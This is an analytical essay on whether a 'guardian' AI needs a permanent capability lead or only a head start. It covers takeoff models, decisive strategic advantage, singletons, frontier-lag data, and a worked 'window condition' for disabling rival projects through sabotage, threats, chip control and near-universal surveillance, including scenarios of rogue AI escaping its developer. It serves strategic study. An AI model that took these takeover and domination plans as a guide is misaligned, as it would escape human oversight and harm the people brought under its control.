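# Does a guardian AI need a permanent capability lead or only a one-time head start?

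## The guardian, the rival and the two answers

A guardian AI is an AI system charged with preventing other AI systems from causing catastrophe. Nobody has built one, and people who take the idea seriously disagree about how strong it would have to be and for how long. Some think one decisive early advantage is enough, because the guardian can use it to install preventive measures that hold even if the guardian never improves again. Others think the guardian has to stay ahead of every rival for as long as rivals are possible. The disagreement matters because a guardian that can stop growing once it has done its work is much less alarming to build than one that has to keep growing indefinitely.

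### What the guardian is for

The case for giving this job to a machine rests mostly on speed and volume. The blog Planned Obsolescence compares it to policing, where the police need cars once criminals have them. AI systems can now find so many flaws in important software that developers have to use AI to patch them in time, and the blog predicts something similar for market fraud, propaganda and armed drones.

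The rival may be a rogue AI, one that acts against human interests and outside the control of any responsible person or institution. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) explains why ordinary security tools might fail against it. Deterrence requires an adversary who notices a threat, weighs it and changes course to avoid punishment. An AI system that can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy may not respond that way to sanctions, lawsuits or even bombing. This leaves prevention, early detection and physical containment, which a guardian would take over.

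The opponent may also be a person with a strong AI, such as someone who steals a trained model and uses it to make a weapon. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, treats this as a proliferation problem and proposes records and location checks for AI chips, security for model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained system), and tests, output filters and customer checks for commercial AI services. A thief probably cannot improve a stolen model much, but a rogue AI might be able to improve itself, which makes it the harder case for any guardian.

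Both answers assume that the guardian does what its operators intend. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, rejects this assumption. It argues that present techniques do not produce such systems, and that learning how to produce them would normally take a lot of trial and error, for which there is no room here. If that is right, no lead, whatever its size, offers protection until somebody solves this problem. There is also a smaller, legal difficulty, because an AI system that obeys its operators has to stay within the law that binds them. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that the "good AI" that the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects to stop "bad AI" might therefore have no legal power to do so.

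### A lead in months and a lead in ability

People use "lead" for two quantities. The time lead is how many months or years a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. The capability gap is how much more capable the leader is than the follower at a given moment.

Suppose developer A stays exactly six months ahead of developer B, so that B's system will be able to do in six months whatever A's can do today. Suppose also that capability comes in units that can be doubled. It does not really, and we can infer little from IQ scores or chess ratings about what a system could do, even for superhuman systems, where a scale would be most useful. Under these assumptions, the ratio of A's capability to B's depends on how fast both are improving, and equals 2 raised to the power of the time lead divided by the doubling time.

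| Both systems double in capability every | Time lead | A's capability as a multiple of B's |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 6 months | 1.07 |
| 12 months | 6 months | 1.41 |
| 3 months | 6 months | 4 |
| 1 month | 6 months | 64 |

If B stays a fixed time behind, the capability gap grows when progress speeds up and shrinks when it slows. Planned Obsolescence applies this to today's AI industry, where the top few companies have been within a few months of one another and their products are fairly interchangeable. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research enormously, a lead of the same few months could make one system vastly more powerful than all the others.

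The best-known version of the point comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which pictures two cyclists climbing a steep hill, one some distance behind the other. The gap between them widens when the front rider crosses the top and starts downhill. In Bostrom's numerical example, the takeoff from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI lasts one year, and one project begins it six months before its nearest competitor. The system takes nine months to reach the "crossover point", beyond which it does most of the work of improving itself, and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore gets there at month 12, when the follower is six months into its own takeoff and three months short of crossover. Although the takeoffs overlap by six months, Bostrom thinks the leader would be in a position to disable the other project. He offers this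 as a serious possibility, not a forecast, and the result depends on the last stretch being so much faster than the first.

### Decisive strategic advantage and singleton

Bostrom calls the leader's position at month 12 a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a superiority in technology and other respects great enough for the project to achieve "complete world domination". The definition describes what the project could do at some moment if it chose to, and does not include a period of time.

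The holder might use the advantage to form a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can exert effective control over the major features of its domain and prevent any threats, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a dominant AI system or a moral code that enforces itself. One of the paper's examples is close to a guardian AI. It is a superintelligent machine that people hardly notice in daily life because it only enforces a few background conditions, such as basic security.

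The holder of a decisive advantage may not use it to form a singleton. Bostrom's example is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union's first bomb in 1949. The United States may have had a decisive military advantage in those years. It could in theory have threatened or carried out strikes on any other country's nuclear programme, as Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann urged at the time. It could also have given up its monopoly in exchange for a strong international authority. It tried a version of this in 1946 with the Baruch plan, but Stalin rejected it and no singleton formed. Bostrom expects a superintelligent AI to hesitate less than a government did, partly because a single agent need not worry that some of its own members will overthrow the rest, and partly because a large enough technological lead would make the takeover easy.

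The definition of a singleton includes the power to prevent threats, so a world order that a later challenger can overthrow either never was a singleton or has stopped being one. It remains open whether a guardian with an early advantage can bring about a singleton, and what it must then keep doing to retain the power that the definition requires. Bostrom writes that a singleton "might be perpetually stable", provided that surveillance and other security technologies develop in a way that lets it stop internal challenges from arising.

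Later writers have also built duration into the other term, decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure other countries about its AI programme, describes it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, stays closer to Bostrom but notes that what counts as such an advantage depends on the period. A technology that would have given someone the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and domination may require a position that neither existing nor future attacks can break. Someone could hold a decisive strategic advantage for only a month under Bostrom's 2014 definition, but not under the one in *Demonstrating Restraint*. Anyone who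 uses the later definition to argue that a decisive strategic advantage is enough for lasting safety has therefore assumed the point in dispute.

### The two answers

Both answers appear in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group. One commenter wrote that even a guardian with thoroughly humane values would need strong egoistic traits in order to "remain superior to other upcoming AIs". Sebastian Hagen replied that the guardian would not necessarily have to stop a hostile AI before its release. He wrote that with enough of a head start in hardware, it could safely contain that AI later by interfering with the machines, without attacking any people.

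Hagen's reply is a short version of the head-start view. Its defenders would say that a guardian's early lead need not be permanent, because the guardian can use it to build lasting protections. Even a brief period far ahead would let the guardian disable the dangerous projects (which some writers call a pivotal act), take control of what every rival needs, such as advanced chips, and set up surveillance that catches new attempts while they are still weak. After that, no rival could grow strong enough to matter.

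Defenders of the maintained-lead view would say that a guardian has to keep working at prevention because its opponents keep learning. Computing power gets cheaper, methods leak, and a safeguard designed against this year's attacks will eventually face an attack its designer did not foresee. Containment therefore holds only while the guardian improves at least as fast as its best rival. The comparison with police cars fits this view well, since a force that never replaced its first cars would soon catch few people.

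Much of the writing on early leads concerns countries or companies, and it does not always keep the two views apart. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements of what it calls the dominance doctrine. It quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, on a "temporary lead" that the leader could turn into a durable advantage, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner on how a lead of only months could be decisive. In the paper's account of the doctrine, the leader's gap grows without limit once AI systems do the research, and the leader also stops all other AI programmes by threat or force. Either of these would keep the leader safe from rivals if it worked, but a guardian that means to stop growing can rely only on stopping the other programmes.

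### A fixed level and a moving one

The head-start view compares rivals with a fixed level of capability, while the maintained-lead view compares them with the guardian. Let R(t) be the capability of the best rival at time t, G(t) the guardian's capability at that time, and B the capability at which a rival could defeat or slip past the prevention that the guardian has installed. The head-start view requires R(t) to stay below B from the day of installation onward, and the guardian's later capability is not part of the condition. The maintained-lead view requires R(t) to stay below G(t) at every moment, so G(t) has to rise as R(t) does.

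An example with invented numbers shows how much the two tests can differ. Suppose the guardian has a capability of 100 and stops improving, its best rival is at 60, and the installed prevention breaks at 1,000. If rivals double every six months, the best of them passes the guardian in a little over four months and breaks the prevention after about two years. If the prevention slows rivals to one doubling every five years, those dates move to about 3.7 years and about 20 years. In both cases, the guardian is weaker than its best rival for most of the time that the prevention holds. But the prevention eventually fails in both cases, so to satisfy the head-start view for good, it has to keep rivals permanently below the level that breaks it, not just slow them down.

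The breaking level, B, may also change. If prevention works by keeping rivals from getting enough chips, B may depend little on how clever the guardian is. If it works by outwitting rivals, such as by spotting hidden programs or seeing through a deception, B is probably close to the guardian's own level, and the fixed test becomes the moving one. The moving test is also imperfect, because where attack is much easier than defence, a guardian could be ahead of every rival and still fail to stop one of them.

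### What would decide it

Whether anyone will get a decisive lead is uncertain. *Demonstrating Restraint* mentions possible compounding effects that could turn a small initial lead into a much larger one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more doubtful, because pushing the frontier forward may be harder than catching up with it, since followers can use the leader's own models. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, sets out a stronger objection in order to answer it. According to this objection, growth will be continuous and spread over many projects, the others will be only slightly behind the frontrunner, and coalitions will form to balance it. If the objection holds, a single guardian can have neither the one-off advantage nor the permanent lead.

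A guardian with a lead may still fail to use it to prevent rivals, as the United States did when it had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. Even if prevention works at first, it may not last. Hendrycks and his colleagues, who advocate nonproliferation, say it "is not a permanent solution to malicious use". They value it because it gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. They are writing about controls that people run, and a guardian AI might do better.

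How quickly the guardian finds a rogue also matters, because a system that has had months to spread and improve is harder to stop than one in its first days. Bostrom points out that watching a few well-funded projects may be enough to keep track of the leader, but stopping all unauthorised work means watching many small groups and individuals. In 2014 he thought AI research needed only a personal computer. If dangerous systems instead require many specialised chips, as the chip controls in *Superintelligence Strategy* presuppose, rogues will be much easier to find for as long as that remains true.

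A guardian that keeps growing could also become a danger itself. Planned Obsolescence describes a future in which one company's AI is so far ahead that the police and the army depend on it entirely, and people have to rely on that company's system to protect them from that same system. A guardian with a permanent capability lead would make something close to this arrangement permanent. Proposals for a deliberately limited guardian, such as Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny", are meant to avoid this, but they can succeed only if a guardian needs a fixed level of capability rather than a lead over its rivals.

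## How a lead grows, holds or shrinks

The value of a time lead depends on how fast capability is growing. The growth rate may depend on capability itself, since AI systems can do part of the research that produces better ones.

### What a fixed time lead is worth

One equation covers most of the possibilities:

dC/dt = k·C^p

Here C is capability, k is the general pace of progress, and p is how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. With p = 0, capability rises by the same amount every year, however able the systems already are. With p = 1, progress is proportional to capability, so capability grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. With p above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

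Suppose the leader and the follower move along the same curve, with the follower a time L behind. When the leader has capability C(t), the follower has C(t − L). The proportional growth rate is k·C^(p−1), and summing it over the interval between the two systems gives

ln(leader / follower) = L × (the leader's average growth rate over the last L)

So a time lead is worth as much as the leader has grown during it. If p is below 1, the proportional growth rate falls as capability rises, and the ratio of leader to follower tends to 1. For example, with p = ½, k = 1 per year and a starting capability of 1, C = (1 + t/2)². A leader three months ahead is 1.19 times as capable as the follower after one year and 1.04 times after ten. The absolute difference still grows, from 0.36 units to about 1.5, so a guardian that needs a fixed margin over its rivals could keep it, while one that needs a fixed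 multiple could not.

If p = 1, the ratio stays at e^(kL). Suppose, again as an illustration, that capability doubles every four months and the lead is three months. The leader then stays about 1.7 times as capable as the follower.

If p is above 1, the ratio grows without bound. The table shows an invented case with p = 2, a starting C of 1, k = 1 per year and the same three-month lead.

| Years since the start | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
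|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3.85 | 26 |

After one year the formula gives the leader infinite capability, which no real system can have, so growth of this kind has to stop at some point. Chips, energy or the time experiments take could stop it, or capability itself could have a ceiling. With a ceiling, the ratio returns to 1. If we add a ceiling at 1,000 times the starting level to the example with four-month doublings, with growth slowing as it gets nearer, the leader's advantage falls from 1.7 times to 1.3 times after about 3.3 years and to 1.02 times after five years.

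If ability has a ceiling and rivals can reach it, a guardian cannot keep a lead in ability, and has to rely on having more hardware or on what it did while it was ahead. This is a difficulty for the view that a guardian must maintain its lead.

The head-start view also has a problem, because the lead disappears if the leader stops improving and its rivals don't. If the leader in the table stops at 0.99 years, when it is 26 times as capable as the follower, the follower will reach the same level three months later unless someone interferes. Strong feedback makes the peak advantage larger, but the advantage still lasts no longer than the time lead. A guardian that plans to stop improving therefore has only that long to slow its rivals down.

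### How strong the feedback might be

Nobody knows p for AI systems that improve themselves, and there are arguments for low and high values. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) collects many of them. A program that speeds up other programs can also be run on its own code, but the first pass might make it 20% faster, the second 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. Mahoney, whom Yampolskiy reviews, has a proof that the complexity of the nth version of a self-improving program grows no faster than the logarithm of n, so later versions would add very little knowledge. In support of a high value, the philosopher David Chalmers argues by induction that a system able to build a slightly better one will lead, after enough generations, to superintelligence. This requires each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate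 gain in the ability to design the next system, which is roughly the case of p = 1.

The pessimistic arguments mostly concern one program working on itself with fixed resources. Yampolskiy does not count buying more memory or faster processors as recursive self-improvement, because it does not make the system better at improving itself. But AI developers buy more chips, and a more capable system may earn the money for them, so the feedback in the world at large could be stronger than inside any one program. In his review, Yampolskiy also cites J. Storrs Hall, who thought an AI would do better to earn money and buy improved hardware or software than to compete with a company like Intel at improving itself.

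*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites a rough estimate from Eth and Davidson (2025) of how much AI could speed up its own development. Recent progress in AI software has been equivalent to doubling the available computing power about every six months. Automating AI research might plausibly make that progress three to six times as fast, cutting the doubling time to between one and two months. A three-month software lead, now equivalent to having 1.4 times the computing power, would then be equivalent to having 2.8 to 8 times as much. The speed-up would be a single jump in k, and the ratio would keep rising only if the faster research led to further acceleration.

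Yampolskiy also proposes an "RSI Convergence Theorem" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), which he derives from a thought experiment and describes as a hypothesis. He reasons that if intelligence has an upper limit, many self-improving systems will eventually reach it by different routes. To run faster, each will then look for the smallest program with that level of ability, and they will all find the same one. He says this could fail if intelligence has no limit, if several different programs are equally small and equally able, or if the systems have adapted to different environments.

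Yampolskiy infers that convergence would produce a singleton. That does not seem to follow, because two copies of the same program can run on different amounts of hardware, pursue different aims and be at war with each other. He speculates that such systems would recognise one another as the same agent and cooperate, but that requires them to share goals as well as problem-solving ability, and a guardian and a rogue AI would presumably have different goals. If the theorem holds, the guardian is in the ceiling case above, in which the rogue eventually becomes just as clever and only resources and position separate them.

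### Takeoff speed and the frontrunner

Bostrom compares the frontrunner's lead with the length of the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, he thinks the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts many years or decades, he thinks several projects will probably go through it at the same time, with none ever far enough ahead to dominate the others. For takeoffs of intermediate length, such as his example of a one-year takeoff with a six-month lead, either could happen.

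The invented case with p = 2 gives the same result. To open a large gap, a lead has to be long compared with the period of fastest growth. Most of the gap opens in the last tenth of the year, when the leader is growing fastest. With a lead of one day instead of three months, the leader would be only 1.3 times as capable as the follower at 0.99 years, instead of 26 times.

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a slow takeoff could also produce a decisive strategic advantage. He assumed a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, and put the chance that a single AI project could gain such an advantage at 30% or more. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought that on several occasions in the last 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should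 be enough when everything goes 10 to 100 times as fast.

Kokotajlo used a simple model to explain how one project could get so far ahead. Each project makes discoveries, chooses which to publish, and can use everyone's published discoveries as well as its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets is ahead of every other project, even though the rest of the world together discovers more. He expected the leading companies to "go quiet" at some point, living on money from investors or governments for about five years and keeping their results to themselves.

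He imagines the lead narrowing to six months during the takeoff and says this would be like 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution, but by his own conversion it would be 5 to 50 years. It would reach his 30-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as it was then.

### Kokotajlo's correction

He later described a more serious problem in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in secret discoveries with a lead in time. If one project has 90 more secret discoveries than another, and projects typically make 30 discoveries a year, the second needs three years to catch up. If they make 300 a year, it needs less than four months. To stay three years ahead while everyone speeds up tenfold, a project needs ten times as many secrets.

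How a lead changes depends on where the leader's progress comes from. If every project kept all its discoveries to itself, the time lead would stay fixed, like the three seconds between two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway one after the other. But suppose 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research. Kokotajlo compares this to a strong wind behind both cars that supplies most of their acceleration. The distance between the cars grows a little, while the time between them shrinks dramatically.

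If leader and follower both draw their progress from the whole field's research, the field's capability, F, replaces each system's own capability in the equation, giving dC/dt = k·F^p for both. They then gain the same amount each year, so the difference between them stays constant and the ratio tends to 1 however large p is. The earlier result for p above 1 therefore holds only for a system whose progress comes mostly from its own research. The share of its progress that a guardian produces itself thus matters more than how many months ahead it is.

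Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong and that there is "a strong automatic force" against a decisive advantage to the extent that the takeoff is spread over many projects. This correction would apply even to a project that never lost a secret. He kept two of his premises, that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are reasonably common and that such a lead would probably be enough for a decisive advantage in a fast-moving world. He also thought that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage.

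A commenter asked him whether the ability to take over would depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. He said it might, and called his model "a bit janky". The distinction matters because if 90 secret discoveries include one that defeats every existing defence, and the guardian can use it within four months, it makes little difference that the rest of the world will make 90 more in that time.

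### When the economy feeds the lead

Kokotajlo's model covers discoveries only. Sytsma adds deployment, hardware and income, and works out when the gap between two economic blocs closes and when it widens. His term decisive economic advantage describes a state in which feedback widens an early lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The central equations, for the case where hardware is plentiful, are

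d(Δx)/dt = φ + λx·Δx + β·Δz

d(Δz)/dt = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz

Δx is the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI technology, and Δz is its advantage in how widely it uses AI. Both are logarithms of ratios. φ and ξ are head starts that fade after a set period. λx and λz measure how fast each gap closes or widens on its own. β is how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and ρ is how strongly better technology leads to wider use. If λx is −0.14, for example, and nothing else acts on the technology gap, half of it disappears in about five years.

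After the head starts have faded, both gaps close only if λx + λz is negative and λx·λz is greater than β·ρ. This condition fails if λx is positive, meaning that better AI directly speeds up AI research, as in an intelligence explosion. It also fails if the two cross-effects, β and ρ, together outweigh the forces that close the gaps. Sytsma calls this second case a development flywheel. For example, if λx and λz are both −0.2 and β and ρ are both 0.25, the gaps widen because λx·λz is 0.04 and β·ρ is 0.0625. A lead can therefore grow even when knowledge spreads freely and AI does not improve itself.

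Scarce hardware can help the leader instead of the follower if the leader spends part of its higher income on chips and data centres. The lead grows if β·μ > λx·(λh + μ), where μ is the rate at which an income advantage becomes a hardware advantage and λh is the rate at which the hardware gap closes. If λx and λh are both −0.2, β has to exceed 0.6 for the lead to grow when μ is 0.05, but only 0.2 when μ is 0.1.

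Sytsma ran 4,000 20-year simulations with values picked at random from wide ranges. About 21% converged. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. The rest diverged slowly, leaving the leader on average only about 30% richer at the end. λx was positive in about 96% of the cases where the gap reached 100 times.

The length of the head start, which ranged from 3 to 24 months, made almost no difference to how many runs converged. With fast investment, 20.4% converged after a 3-month head start and 21.6% after a 24-month one. A longer head start did make the divergence more extreme, as the share of runs that reached a 100-fold divergence rose from 46% to 62%. In this model, whether a lead lasts depends on feedback, and the size of the initial lead mostly affects how fast it grows.

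Sytsma also simulated a follower that starts to resist once the leader's income is five times its own. A package of moderate measures against the leader's chips, learning and investment kept the leader's income below 100 times the follower's in 68% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6% of cases with one.

The percentages should not be read as probabilities, and Sytsma does not present them as such. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five draws in eight were positive regardless of the other parameters. The upper limit also looks high. He derives it from the software speed-up mentioned earlier, assuming that half of software progress counts towards quality and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader, which gives 0.53 a year. Such a speed-up would add a steady 0.53 a year to the logarithm of the gap. Used as λx, it instead adds an amount proportional to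 the gap, which is much more once the gap is large. He notes that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, the gap would become very large but stay finite instead of diverging without bound.

The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that nobody loses control of it. A guardian exists because people might lose control, so only parts of the model apply. Learning from wide use and paying for hardware out of income both favour whoever operates in the open, with customers and power stations. A rogue AI in hiding could do little of either. It could still benefit from a positive λx if it had enough computing power to do research on itself, so the race between a guardian and an escaped system needs separate treatment.

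A country could also dominate by outgrowing the others, without attacking anyone. Sytsma reports that Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, argued in 2025 that different growth rates could give one side de facto strategic dominance through economic size alone. For example, a country with a quarter of world output that grows by 30% a year, while the rest grows by 3%, will have half of world output in under five years and 99% in about 25. These rates are illustrative, and no large economy has grown at anything like 30% a year. If every country grew at the same rate, the shares would never change, so the argument depends on either a barrier that stops the others from adopting the same technology or feedback with p above 1, where the larger economy grows faster because it is larger.

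For a guardian backed by such a country, 25 years of uninterrupted growth is a long time in which a serious accident could happen elsewhere. Outgrowing other countries seems a better way to keep a lead than to gain one quickly.

### Copying and theft

Followers can also catch up by stealing the leader's technology. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo recalled that spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. Kokotajlo took the Soviet case as evidence that a project can keep a lead of several years even when its secrets leak.

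He also argued that theft will not speed up along with research, because spies will still take as long as ever to get hired and trusted. Suppose a rival steals the leader's best system once a year, needs two months to put it to use, and makes no progress of its own. Its lag then swings between 2 and 14 months. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is about 11 times as capable when the lag is longest. If it doubles every month, the leader is more than 16,000 times as capable. Fast progress therefore makes occasional theft much less useful to a follower, unless AI also speeds up theft, which Kokotajlo thought possible.

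There is little public evidence on theft from AI companies today. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that security experts at major AI companies assume the Chinese Communist Party has probably already penetrated those companies. This is a second-hand report of unnamed people's beliefs, and it does not establish that anyone has taken a leading model. If the experts are right, a guardian built inside one of these companies could start with a much smaller lead than its developers think.

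A rival that steals a finished model without the methods behind it falls behind again as the leader improves. If the leader is a guardian that has stopped improving, a single theft is enough for the rival to match it permanently.

Secrecy slows copying, but *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* lists it among the things that might shorten a lead, because a project that does not sell its innovations earns less than competitors that do. Governments might also forbid secrecy. Planned Obsolescence expresses interest in a rule that would require AI companies to offer for sale any model they use internally, so that no company could gain a large hidden advantage. The rule is meant to protect people from the leading company, but it would also make it difficult for a company to give a guardian a private head start.

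### The leads that developers have had

Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. A model's stay also ends when its own company releases a better one, so these figures may understate how far ahead a company is of its competitors.

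Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. An Epoch AI analysis from before then put the lag at three months. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Epoch AI has recorded no frontier model from outside the United States in that time.

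The lag depends on the kind of ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. These matter more to a guardian than most other abilities because a rogue AI would have to spread through other people's computers. In September, the lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

Public benchmarks may also make followers look closer to the leader than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see, and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Its data are imperfect, and some of the private results may understate open models' abilities because the outside companies that host them can degrade their performance. Still, a gap of four months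 on public benchmarks could easily be seven or eight months in reality.

The measured lag also depends on the method. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) takes a new open model's score and finds when a closed model first reached it. By this method, the open model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026 because it matched GPT-5.4, but it scored 51 on the index used, when the best closed model already had 60. The method also measures the lag on the day a follower releases a model, when the lag is shortest, and the lag then grows until the next release. Sometimes a follower quickly gets close to the leader without matching it. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes how DeepSeek-R1 appeared four months after o1-preview as the first really capable open reasoning model, but did not fully catch up.

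The table converts the main figures into the quantities used above. The capability ratios are illustrative and assume p = 1. The last column shows how fast progress would have to be, as a multiple of its speed in the Industrial Revolution, for each lead to be equivalent to Kokotajlo's 30 years.

| Time lead | Where it comes from | Ratio if capability doubles every 4 months | Ratio if it doubles every month | Speed at which it equals 30 years |
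|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | Median stay at the top since February 2024 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 220 times |
| 4 months | Average open-weight lag in 2026 | 2 | 16 | 90 times |
| 7 months | Average Chinese lag since 2023 | 3.4 | 128 | 51 times |
| 12 months | GPT-4's stay at the top | 8 | 4,096 | 30 times |

A seven-week lead falls outside the range of speeds that Kokotajlo considered, while the four-month and seven-month leads fall in the faster half of it. So if today's leads persist, nobody will have a decisive advantage unless progress becomes far faster than it is now.

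The pattern in these figures may not persist, because they come from a period when developers learned a great deal from one another, and they cover only models that the public can use. A company could have much better models that it hasn't released, as Planned Obsolescence warns, and a state project might publish nothing. The wind in Kokotajlo's comparison has been strong, but it would weaken if the leading developers did most of their research with their own AI systems and stopped publishing. The figures also don't show which value of p applies, because doubling an index score has no clear meaning.

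They are more informative about how long a guardian would stay ahead if it stopped improving. If a developer built a guardian at today's frontier and froze it, anyone with enough hardware could download a model of similar general ability after about four months, or perhaps eight if the private tests are right. A model with similar cyber capabilities would be available after six or seven months. Unless the guardian had slowed its rivals in the meantime, it would then face equally capable systems run by people unknown to its operators. A fall in the cost of building a dangerous system would not lengthen this period.

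A guardian might have even less time against a rogue AI. The figures measure how long a competitor needs to build a comparable system, but a rogue that escapes from the leading developer already has that developer's capability, so it starts with no lag.

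## Turning a head start into lasting prevention

To put the head-start view into practice, a leader has to finish several jobs before its time lead runs out.

### What the leader has to do

The leader would have to start with the projects close behind it, because they will catch up soonest. It could persuade their owners, buy them out, sabotage their work, threaten them with force or make an agreement with them. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives the example of an enforceable treaty that creates a joint international AI project and punishes countries that defect. He thinks this would give the project's leaders a decisive strategic advantage without open violence.

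Stopping these projects achieves little if others can start next year, so the leader also has to secure what a new project needs, mainly chips, data centres, trained models and research results.

Chips are probably the easiest of these to control. Only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that governments use this to enforce caps on computing power, partly through security features in the chips. The caps are meant to stop anyone from building AI that surpasses people across the board, which would rule out most guardians as well. But a leader with influence over the same companies could use the same method to cut off the supply of new chips without finding any hidden projects, although it would still have to track down the chips already in use.

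Researchers at Forethought have discussed a similar strategy for space. SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and they ask whether the country could use this lead to lock out its rivals. A leader that controls something its rivals need does not have to outperform them in everything else.

Trained models are harder to control, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, and a thief needs only one copy. The leader's model is the most dangerous one to lose. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, cites a scale of five security levels, on which a developer at the top level could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Observers generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no quick fix would bring a company to level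 4 or 5 within a few months. The developers of a guardian would therefore have to improve their security before they take the lead.

The leader can stop new research, but it cannot make people forget what has already been published, so it has to hope that those ideas are of little use without chips.

The leader will also have missed some projects, and people will try to start others, so it needs to monitor for both. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) suggests that an institution run by AI systems might be able to hold on to power by watching only for people building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival institution of similar economic or military strength, or leaving for parts of space outside its control.

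The most thorough monitoring Finnveden and colleagues consider assigns one loyal, human-level AI system to every person. They estimate that in 2022, renting processors with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person around the clock costs about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion people costs about $700 trillion, or seven times the world's annual output. They expect the price to fall a great deal, since computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade in the past, and they expect AI to make the world much richer. Another decade at those rates would reduce the total to between $2 trillion and $120 trillion a year.

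A leader could not do this with a lead of a few months, but it could afford to watch large data centres. Ten such systems at each of 10,000 sites would cost less than $9 billion a year at the 2022 price. This monitoring would be enough only if dangerous projects need large data centres.

### The window condition

Let L be the leader's time lead at the moment it becomes able to act. Let D be the time its operators need to decide, S the time needed to stop existing rivals, and M the time needed to secure the inputs and complete the monitoring. The plan works if

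L > D + S + M

This is slightly too strict, because stopping the known rivals may also slow the ones that the leader has overlooked, for example if the chips they were waiting for never arrive. If they now progress at 1/s of their former speed, the time that remains after deciding and stopping is worth s times as much, and the condition becomes

s × (L − D − S) > M

The table shows two invented cases, both with a lead of six months and with s = 1.

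| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Time lead | 6 months | 6 months |
| Deciding | 1 month | 3 months |
| Stopping rivals | 2 weeks | 2 months |
| Inputs and monitoring | 3 months | 12 months |
| Total time needed | 4.5 months | 17 months |

The first case resembles Bostrom's example, in which the leader reaches strong superintelligence with its nearest competitor six months behind. Its operators agreed in advance what they would do, and the system can disable other projects in ways nobody knows how to block. It finishes six weeks early. In the second case, the leader's system is only somewhat better than the best human experts. A government has to deliberate, the leader has to use ordinary sabotage and pressure, and inspectors have to visit sites in person. When it has stopped the known rivals, the leader has one month left for a job that takes twelve. It can still succeed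 only if stopping them has slowed everyone else more than twelvefold.

It is easy to underestimate how long it takes to decide to use a head start. Pimpale thinks the American atomic advantage lasted until the mid-1950s, because the Soviet Union needed some years after its first bomb to be able to deliver one. Senior officers favoured a preventive war, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. Eisenhower objected that there weren't "enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Those years might well have been enough if the United States had been willing to accept the deaths.

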